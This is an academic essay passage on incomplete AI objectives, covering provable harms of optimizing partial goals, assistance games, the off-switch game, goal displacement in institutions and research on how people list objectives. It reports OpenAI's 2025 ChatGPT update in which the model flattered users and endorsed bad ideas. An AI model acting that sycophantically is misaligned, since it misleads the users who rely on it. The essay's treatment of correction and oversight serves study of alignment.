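Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that an incomplete list can go wrong. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a machine. More of any attribute is better, each has a lowest possible level, and a shared limit on resources keeps them from all rising forever. The machine makes no mistakes in raising a score that depends only on the attributes the person mentioned, and that score is its only connection to what the person wants.

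As an illustration, suppose the bus authority has 100 vehicle-hours a day and divides them between busy lines (*a*) and outlying areas (*b*). Its true value is

$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour in one place is worth less than the one before. The authority's tool counts only *a*, and the service starts at (40, 60).

| Hours on busy lines (what the tool counts) | Hours in outlying areas | True value |
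|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The tool improves the service at first, because the busy lines were short of buses. At 60 hours the gain is gone, and after that every rise in the tool's score makes the authority worse off. A manager who saw only the score would think the project was improving every month.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains the last row. If the machine's search settles on a final state, every attribute the person left out ends at its lowest possible level. As long as one hour remains in the outlying areas, the tool can raise its score by moving that hour to a busy line. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state need not be bad. It would be the right one if nobody lived in the outlying areas.

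Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Write *U*(*s*) for the person's value in state *s*, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that the available resources allow that state. In the bus example *C* is *a* + *b* − 100. The condition is that for every level *u*, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Now choose any level of value, however low. If at least one attribute that the person left out can fall far enough, full optimization will take the person below that level, whichever incomplete list they wrote and whatever algorithm the machine uses.

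The bus example illustrates only the first theorem, since service can't fall below zero hours and the loss stops at a value of 10. An attribute such as the authority's reserves is closer to the main theorem, because reserves can turn into debt that can keep growing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but reward it only for revenue and engagement. Total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes, so the designers could not have avoided the loss by choosing a different pair.

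The model assumes that more of one attribute always uses up resources that the others need, but institutions are often protected because gains in one area can support others. If the busy lines made a profit, extra hours there could pay for more service in the outlying areas, and a tool that counted only the busy lines might help both. The theorems also describe a machine that optimizes as far as it can. In the example, a tool that stops after moving ten hours does no harm, but an authority that doesn't know the shape of its own value function can't tell in advance where to stop.

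### Correcting the objective along the way

One of the paper's two remedies is to make the machine hold constant everything its objective doesn't mention, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. In the bus example, that means leaving 60 hours in the outlying areas. Since all 100 hours are in use, the tool could then do nothing. It would also need a list of what to leave alone, which the authority was unable to write.

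The other remedy is repeated correction. At regular intervals a person looks at the state of the world and gives the machine a new score, keeps the old one or switches it off. This guarantees nothing if the machine may destroy an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it is efficient, meaning that it gives up such attributes only when doing so frees resources for the ones it counts. The person should then have the machine count the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses:

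$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

For the buses this is 1/(2√*a*) on the busy lines and 1/(2√*b*) in the outlying areas. At (40, 60) the figures are 0.079 and 0.065, so the authority is right to have its tool count the busy lines for now. At (50, 50) both are 0.071, and it should switch the tool off. If the board checks after every five hours moved, it will stop there, with the value having risen from 14.07 to 14.12 to 14.14. If it first checks after 40 hours, the value will have fallen to 13.42, and the board will have to tell the tool to count the outlying areas instead.

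The proof holds only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react, and never makes it harder for them to change its score. People must also be able to see the current state and know what matters most in it. They don't need to write down *V*, but they must notice that an extra hour would now do more good in the outlying areas than on the busy lines.

Lindblom had recommended small steps for much the same reason, and also relied on other people to raise whatever the decision makers had neglected. In his example, a president and his advisers plan new highways to serve defence, traffic and economic development. The states and the toll-road authorities object to what the plan leaves out, and years later church leaders notice that people are driving on Sundays instead of coming to services. Such correction takes time, and it works only for people who can make themselves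 heard. If software can redraw a whole network in a week, the outlying districts have little chance to complain before it is redrawn again.

The result counts against setting a goal once and never revising it. It doesn't show that AI should help choose goals, because people make all the corrections in the model. The argument for restriction can therefore still hold if its third premise is replaced with the claim that people will notice what they left out soon enough to correct it. For the bus authority, that depends on monitoring and isn't obviously true. Its board may meet four times a year, and few transit agencies track the passengers their buses leave behind.

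### Software that is unsure of the objective

A machine that relies only on people to correct its score treats that score as certain until someone changes it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different design in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, which researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them by watching the person. The shared payoff gives the machine a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach it.

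Suppose the authority's software could move ten hours to the busy lines, and it gives equal probability to the board counting this as a gain of 4 or a loss of 6. Making the change without consulting the board has an expected value of ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1. If the software consults the board first, the board will approve only the gain, so the expected value is ½ × 4 = 2. Consulting is therefore better than acting alone or doing nothing, as long as the burden of consulting is less than 2. If the probability of a gain rises to 90 percent, the expected value is 3 without consulting and 3.6 with it, so consulting is worth at most 0.6. Once the gain is certain, consulting adds no value. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, uses this reasoning to explain when a machine would let a person switch it off.

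Asking helps only because the board can refuse. If the board approves every proposal without reading it, asking also has an expected value of −1.

Until recently, researchers had tried the approach only on small problems. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told what they were building. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People who worked with the assistant needed significantly fewer actions to finish. But it helped only one person at a time, and each person had a particular structure to complete.

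An institution differs on both points. If several people's wishes count, they may have reasons to mislead the machine, as Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Suppose three board members want to give busy lines 70, 50 and 30 percent of service, and the software averages their answers to get 50. The member who wants 70 can say 100 and raise the average to 60.

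The board may also have no settled objective for the software to learn. If Lindblom and March were right, its members are still finding out what they want, and will do so partly through the software's proposals. Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), in which a machine helps a person who learns what he likes only by trying things. They found that the people who choose best alone are not always the easiest to help, since a machine learns more from someone whose choices reveal what he has discovered. This is progress on Lindblom's objection, but the person in the model still has fixed preferences to discover.

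Past behaviour is an especially poor guide to what an institution wants. Software that studied ten years of the authority's timetables might conclude that the authority didn't care about the outlying districts, when it had no money to serve them. Inferring a single hidden objective from behaviour therefore works badly when applied to an institution instead of a person, though asking before acting still works well if the software asks the right office.

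### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't state what the parties must do in every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list some usual causes: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of everything and writing it down takes effort. AI designers similarly make errors, care about things that are hard to measure, and face high engineering costs.

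Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Employment contracts have gaps, but they work because law and custom fill those gaps. A worker whose boss tells him to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in his path, though nothing in his contract mentions vases. A robot rewarded only for moving the boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that developers need to build machines that can draw on the same norms in situations their instructions don't cover.

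Language models have narrowed this gap because they learn a great deal about ordinary customs from text, and most would avoid the vase without being told to. They are less likely to take into account the bus authority's 2019 promise to keep one district's route, unless somebody tells them about it.

This comparison suits institutions better than assistance games do, because institutions already run on incomplete instructions. The city council's mandate to the bus authority doesn't cover shared vans, and the authority has procedures for deciding whether it may run them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart centred their 1986 theory of ownership on the right to decide what a contract leaves open. An institution can also assign the right to decide what its software's objective leaves open. If a new hospital opens and the objective doesn't cover hospitals, the software could send the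 head of planning a question about moving a stop, and send the board a question about the split between districts.

The authority would then not need to foresee every case, but it would need software that detects when a case falls outside its instructions, which an optimizing system doesn't do by default.

### Objectives that institutions expect to revise

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is difficult to treat the objectives of risk management as fixed in advance. They review how these objectives are set in organizations that build or use the most capable AI systems. Existing frameworks often place this step at the start and also recommend continuous refinement. Ziosi and colleagues find the two hard to combine, because what an organization learns when it identifies and analyses risks affects what it should aim for.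 They list the timing of revisions as an open problem, and they want organizations to have first principles so that they don't improvise an answer to each surprise. Their subject is safety objectives, but a bus authority that revised its aims after every bad month would have the same problem.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, propose a design for software that would keep an organization's objectives under review. One part models the organization's intentions, policies and lines of responsibility, and another models its physical operations. A layer between them turns objectives into constraints for an optimizer and passes the operating results back. Shen and colleagues, who list affiliations with the University of Hong Kong and the company OptiMax AI, present the design as a conceptual framework with three industrial case studies.

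Such a system would expose omissions sooner, which repeated correction requires. But the results it reports depend partly on its own actions. If the bus authority's tool moves service hours away from the outlying areas, fewer people there will ride, and the next quarter's figures will appear to justify giving coverage less weight. A board that approves each revision itself should ask for the ridership figures from before the cut.

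## How measures chosen for a tool replaced an institution's aims

In that last example, the board would start to care less about the outlying districts because of figures its own software had produced, without any member having proposed the change. According to premise 4 of the argument for restriction, this shouldn't happen, because a system that works to stated ends leaves them unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't settle the matter, since it describes how a machine with an incomplete objective affects the world, while premise 4 is about how the machine affects the institution that owns it.

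### Displacement, capture and what resembles them

Sociologists knew of this problem long before offices were automated. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) argued that a bureaucracy needs officials who follow rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel a little more strongly about the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load. Officials then become attached to the rules instead of the aims the rules were meant to serve. Merton called this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". In decision analysis terms, officials come to treat a means objective as a fundamental one.

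Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens had ties to the country, but Balchen's absence was evidence of such ties.

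The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related process in *Value Capture* (2024). A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simplified version, usually a number. Value capture occurs when that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adjusted to their own circumstances.

Nguyen's example of a captured group comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations published a ranking of countries by quality of life, along with a long report on how much the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to rise in the ranking, although a higher place brought no reward.

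In value capture, an institution adopts a value from outside, whereas in goal displacement, the rule that replaces its goal may be one it wrote itself. If the bus authority buys software with a built-in punctuality score and comes to run its service by that score, that is value capture, because the score came from the vendor. If it comes to run the service by the board's own 80 percent target instead, that is displacement without capture. Nguyen also describes "application capture", in which people keep stating their aim in the old words but use the metric to judge whether they have achieved it. An institution's goal can therefore change while its mission statement stays the same.

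Some cases resemble this one but differ from it. A driver who skips a stop to meet the monthly figure, knowing that it hurts passengers, is gaming the measure. A planner who wrongly believes that punctual buses get more people to work has made an honest mistake. If the board votes in public to make punctuality its main aim, it has revised its goal openly, which premise 4 allows. Nguyen also doesn't object to using a proxy in a controlled way, where people pick a convenient number, check now and then whether it still serves them, and drop it if it doesn't.

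It can be hard to tell an honest error from goal displacement while the measure and the aim agree. Once somebody points out that they no longer agree, people who made an honest error will want a new measure. If the goal has been displaced, they will keep using the old one to make decisions.

### From a good customer to a credit score above 500

Before a system can predict anything, somebody has to turn the institution's aim into a target variable, the quantity the system will predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to know who is creditworthy and may have its software predict who will miss a loan payment.

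In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) report how one company translated its aims into measures. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce business, which owned a firm they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers.

A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff judged quality by a person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to whether the person could get financing. Since dealers had different standards, the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person.

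Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the data scientists had too few to work with. They did have rough credit scores for about a tenth of the leads, and hoped to predict the rest. But the scores came in ranges that differed between sources, such as 476–525 in one and 451–500 in another. The business analysts then offered a shortcut. According to market research and trade wisdom, a person's chances of approval rose sharply above a score of 500, so a good lead came to mean someone who scored above that.

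Each step was a reasonable response to missing data, but together the steps changed who would benefit. Suppose one local dealer would have financed a woman with a score of 480. CarCorp would send her details to that dealer under the earlier definition, but to nobody under the final one. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the earlier definition was better, because a system trained on dealers' past decisions could also repeat their prejudices. They found that the team never explicitly debated such questions, and that the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business mattered far more.

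The model did little better than a coin flip on people with credit scores near 500, and CarCorp halted the project. Its business therefore never changed, so this isn't a case of displacement. But the staff's idea of the problem had changed. When an analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell low credit scores apart, not how hard it is to define a good lead. Analysts and data scientists had redefined the aim three times, treating each change as a technical matter.

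### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The developer of one widely used tool had it predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year and offered the result as a prediction of need.

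*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared that tool's scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A Black patient therefore had to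 be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, even though the tool did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues first used a simulation to estimate the size of the problem. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No real tool could match that, because it would have to predict illnesses that were already given in the simulation.

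They then trained new predictors in the same way, and changed only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7 percent were. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the hospital's actual enrolment, 1.3 percent of the sample, with what it would have been if the same number of places had gone strictly by one prediction or the other:

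| Who gets the places | Black patients among them | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Those with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Those with the worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

If the hospital selected patients by predicted health instead of predicted cost, the same number of places would go to patients with about 60 percent more chronic illness in total. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the racial bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with the same scores had been picked at random.

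The developer chose cost as the measure, and the Society of Actuaries used it too, judging the accuracy of ten of the most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. That kind of evaluation could not have revealed the problem. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer asks developers to run basic audits before a product reaches a patient, but this tool would have passed an audit that compared its predictions with costs.

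Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

That response suggests an honest error. There were reasons to choose cost, since the programmes were partly meant to save money and sicker patients do cost more on average. Nobody seems to have decided, or even come to feel, that cost mattered more than need. Yet until outsiders obtained the data, hospitals offered scarce care to the patients with the highest expected bills and described them as those with the greatest need. Premise 4 held for the hospitals' stated aim but not for the one they pursued.

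### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, who had the authority to set Facebook's goals, announced a new one for the teams that design its News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. The teams had been helping people find relevant content, and would now help them have "more meaningful social interactions", as quoted in SocialNewsDesk's *Facebook's News Feed Change and Your Newsroom*.

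A ranking system can't use "meaningful" without a definition, and a commentary in Fortune (2018) predicted that Facebook would supply its own. The company built a score. According to an internal note described in a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT, in the first half of 2018 a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji (such as a heart or an angry face) or a share without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment 30. A significant comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so a five-word insult could qualify but a one-word message of congratulations could not. The score also depended on the relationship between the people involved.

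The weights came from experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. A comment counted as much as 30 likes because of its effect on posting, whether or not anyone found the exchange meaningful. This fits the report in CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook came up with the plan in a hurry after internal charts showed engagement falling.

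The first signs of trouble came from outside Facebook. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that, about a year after the change, articles on divisive subjects were doing better and angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook's own staff had reached similar conclusions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal memos, and the publishers' trade group News Media Alliance quotes one in which staff wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among re-shares". A Facebook spokesman responded to a much broader charge than the one in the memo, saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades.

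Facebook was slow to make repairs. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff proposed several and that Zuckerberg resisted some of them. According to a 2020 memo, the company would not launch one change if it significantly lowered the interactions score. Facebook did treat health and civic posts differently that spring, and by September 2020 a reaction emoji was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that after Facebook cut the angry face's value to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

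The 2020 memo is the best evidence of displacement in any of these cases. Staff had told the company that the score no longer tracked the aim, and the company used the score to decide whether to act on the warning. But engagement may have been the real aim from the start, with "meaningful" as its public name, and the way Facebook set the weights supports this reading. If so, the measure did what the company wanted, and the episode is a reason to doubt that institutions give their software the goals they announce, rather than evidence against premise 4.

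### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 and fixed it within days. It wanted ChatGPT to be helpful, and in one update it trained the underlying model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

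Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It withdrew the update after users complained in public, and said that in future it would hold back a model over such behaviour even if the numbers looked good.

In this one decision, OpenAI gave the measure more weight than its testers' judgement of what the company wanted. The company quickly reversed the decision, which makes this an honest error. It probably helped that anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation, whereas a Facebook user can't see which posts the ranking has pushed down.

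### Boston's school start times

Boston's schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them. By 2017 most of the city's high-school students started before 8 a.m., which sleep researchers consider harmful for teenagers. The district asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for help. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin describe the resulting optimization model in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). The model searched for sets of start times and showed how much of one objective the city would have to give up to get more of another.

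The Boston School Committee, which had the authority to choose the objectives, voted unanimously for a policy in December 2017. The committee wanted more older students to start at 8 a.m. or later, fewer young children to finish after 4 p.m., schools with many medically fragile students to have suitable hours, and the district to save money on buses that it could spend in classrooms.

The plan did very well by these standards. The share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. would fall from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 percent. But more than four-fifths of the schools would have new hours, and some elementary schools would start at 7:15 a.m. and send children home in the early afternoon. Parents protested that they couldn't rearrange their jobs and childcare. About two weeks after the announcement, the superintendent withdrew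 the plan.

Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, wrote a Boston Globe article headlined *Don't Blame the Algorithm for Doing What Boston School Officials Asked*. They were right that the software had followed its instructions. Premise 3 failed here because the committee's priorities did not include keeping each school's hours close to the ones families had organized their lives around, which mattered a great deal to parents.

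Premise 4 held up better. Nobody in Boston came to care more about bus savings because a model could calculate them. The city published the plan before it took effect, and any parent could look up a school and understand the result without knowing about optimization. The patients whom the health tool ranked too low had no published list to check.

The withdrawal was not obviously the right outcome. It kept start times that the city had not reformed for 30 years, and most high-school students still started before 8 a.m. The old timetable also involved trade-offs, but families had already adapted to them, and it is easier to organize people against a visible loss than in favour of more sleep for teenagers.

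### More code, and not as many more releases

Companies now set targets for what their staff produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months. The officer measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month, meaning proposed code changes that the company had accepted.

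The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and the main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

Because developers could game a public target of this kind, He and colleagues checked whether the extra work was real, and they conclude that it was. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Nor does routine maintenance seem to have padded the count, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues add that none of their checks shows how much the added code accomplished.

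The target also did not measure a change in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review grew from about 19 to 84 percent. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage might not have increased that share.

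According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Both studies found a gap between a measure and the result that people wanted from it. Neither shows displacement, which would require managers to learn of the gap and keep treating the count as the goal. The gap may also have harmless explanations, such as larger releases or a delay before new code reaches customers. But a company that saw only its count of pull requests would believe it had doubled its productivity and would have no reason to look for the gap.

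### The objection that people chose every measure

Someone who thinks AI should only pursue the objectives it is given can answer that people, not tools, chose these measures. A developer chose to predict cost, Facebook's staff decided that a comment was worth 30 likes, and an executive chose to count pull requests. Balchen's case involved no software. On this view, the cases show that people choose measures badly, which has little to do with AI.

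The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't save premise 4. That premise is about whether an institution's ends stay the same while a system works towards them, and they can change no matter who is to blame. The objection also creates a difficulty for premise 2, which reserves value judgements for people who have authority over the institution and answer for it. A hospital asked for the patients with the greatest need, and the health tool's developer, which had no authority over any hospital's aims, decided to measure need by cost. A rule that AI may only be an executor would not have prevented this, because the tool was already only an executor.

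The tools contributed to this because software needs a definite quantity, so somebody has to pick a substitute for "need" even where the institution could have left the matter to judgement. The software then makes the same mistake in every case. If 40 doctors each chose patients by their own idea of need, some of their errors would cancel out, but errors from a single score do not.

But that comparison can make the doctors look better than they were. The spending gap that skewed the health tool's results came from years of care decisions made by people. None of these cases includes a similar institution that did the same work without a tool, and researchers and reporters are more likely to write about tools that go wrong. The cases show that an institution's actual aim can drift from its stated one, but they don't show how often this happens or how much of it would have happened without a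 tool.

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule, and a defender of restriction needs a narrower premise. A system may well leave an institution's aims unchanged if the people responsible for those aims approve the measure, see the results in some form other than the measure, and can stop the system. Boston met all three conditions. The hospitals met only the last, since they could have stopped using the tool but had no reason to.

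An institution can meet these conditions without advice from AI, so the failure of premise 4 is not by itself a reason for AI to help choose objectives. The bus authority's board could vote on what counts as "on time" instead of accepting the vendor's default, and have someone independent of the vendor count the passengers left behind at stops.

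## Using AI to help decision makers list their objectives

The argument for participation needs its own evidence. Its easiest premises to test are (a), that people state their objectives badly, and (b), that AI can help them do better. Decision analysts have measured how much people leave out when they list their objectives and, more recently, how good an AI system's list is.

### Value-focused thinking

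Keeney (2021) observes that people facing a decision usually think of a solution and, if the first one would work, take it. Keeney's alternative is value-focused thinking, in which people work out what they want to achieve before they look for options. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney puts "values first" because options matter only as means to achieve them. If the bus authority's board starts from what it wants its buses to do, rather than from a vendor's offer of punctuality software, it may end up leasing vans, which no vendor had offered.

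The people involved begin by writing down everything they want from the decision. Then they ask why each item matters. Suppose a board member writes "buy 20 more buses". Asked why, the member may answer that passengers would wait less and so get to work sooner. Getting people to work is one of the authority's purposes, so the questions stop there. It is a fundamental objective, and the new buses and shorter waits are means to it. According to *Value-Focused Thinking*, the summary of Keeney's book, people often discover missing objectives while sorting their lists this way.

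Finally, they check the fundamental objectives against nine properties:

| Property | What it requires | How the bus authority's list could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Each objective is needed to identify the best option | It includes printing costs in a choice between networks that differ by millions of dollars |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | It includes a lower price of diesel |
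| Complete | The list covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | It leaves out people without a car |
| Measurable | A clear measure can capture each objective | It includes "improve the spirit of the city" |
| Operational | People can get the information they need to judge the options | It includes fewer missed job interviews, which nobody records |
| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately and then combine the results | It includes both more buses and fuller buses, though an extra bus is worth little if nobody rides it |
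| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | It includes both punctual buses and workers who arrive on time |
| Concise | Similar objectives form one group | It has a separate entry for waits at each of 40 stops |
| Understandable | Everyone concerned can follow it | It includes "minimize headway variance" |

A board can check whether an objective is measurable by looking at that objective alone, but it has to look at the whole list to see whether anything is missing or counted twice. Decomposability matters most if the list will become an objective function. A weighted sum, such as the formula for skipping stops, adds up a score for each objective, and the total makes sense only if each objective can be valued independently of the others.

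### How much people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people could list their own objectives for decisions they knew well. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and matched these to what they had already written. A ticked objective without a match was one they cared about but had missed.

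| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked, on average | Already on their own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executives on a weekend course) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant. The students looking for internships did no better than the others, although they were making the decision at the time, had a week to think about it, and could consult other people.

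The internship students rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had thought of themselves, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale. An objective that only five students had ticked scored 4.7, and one that the researchers had made up as a check scored 2.9. When the executives ranked their top ten objectives a week later, 35 percent gave first place to one they had failed to list.

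The master list may exaggerate the gap. For internships it contained "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", which overlap so much that the list would fail Keeney's own test for redundancy. But participants could match one of their own objectives to several on the list, and some did so loosely. One matched a multicultural group of coworkers to opportunities to meet senior managers. Some people may also have acquired an objective by reading the list, rather than having forgotten it. Lindblom's car buyer, who doesn't think about beauty until he starts looking at cars, could be an example of either.

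Bond and colleagues did not study the decisions themselves, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people who omit objectives choose worse. They did find the same pattern at Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disk drives. In 1995 the company was forming a single software business from about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, employees, shareholders and society, and sent them their lists to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36 percent, and only one named more than half. According to the abstract of Keeney's own account, in *MCDM Applications Abstracts*, the company used the combined list to discuss what its vision and mission statements should contain.

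Seagate's managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, so an institution can fill the gaps in one person's list by combining several, which a student working alone can't do. As a rough illustration, if each executive's list were a random 36 percent of the total, three lists would cover about 74 percent of it and five would cover about 89 percent. Real lists aren't random samples, though, and only one of the 12 executives mentioned being a good corporate citizen, so a smaller group could have missed it. The case also can't show what all 12 missed, because the complete list contained only the objectives they had named.

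Premise (a) is therefore well supported for people who list their objectives on their own. It is weaker for an institution that asks many of its members separately and combines their answers, though few boards do this before they vote.

### Remedies that need no AI

Two years later, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for causes and remedies. They first asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for buying a poster. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and 36 percent said they had not thought hard enough.

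In one experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. The researchers then gave them different requests to add more:

| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| A warning that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives, and a request to add any others | 2.77 |
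| The warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
| The warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The warning, and four categories to think about | 3.56 |

Only one student in five added any objectives after the plain request. Students added more when they were given the warning, and a higher target also increased the number they added. Across all the requests, students rated the objectives they added about as important as their original ones.

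Showing people categories of objectives gave mixed results. Twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then went through categories such as "personal objectives after graduating" and found about 30 percent more relevant objectives. But business students who saw categories before they wrote anything missed as many objectives as students who had no help, an average of 7.9 each. Some of the doctoral students' improvement therefore probably came from having a second try.

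Students who began with four sample objectives for choosing a business school did worse, missing 10.8 objectives on average. Bond and colleagues connect this with a finding from memory research that seeing some items from a set makes it harder to recall the rest. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

These results set a high standard for premise (b). The chair of the bus authority could read out the warning and ask every member for nine more objectives, which would take only a few minutes. An AI system has to do better than this exercise, not just better than a board that makes no effort.

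### ChatGPT and six expert lists

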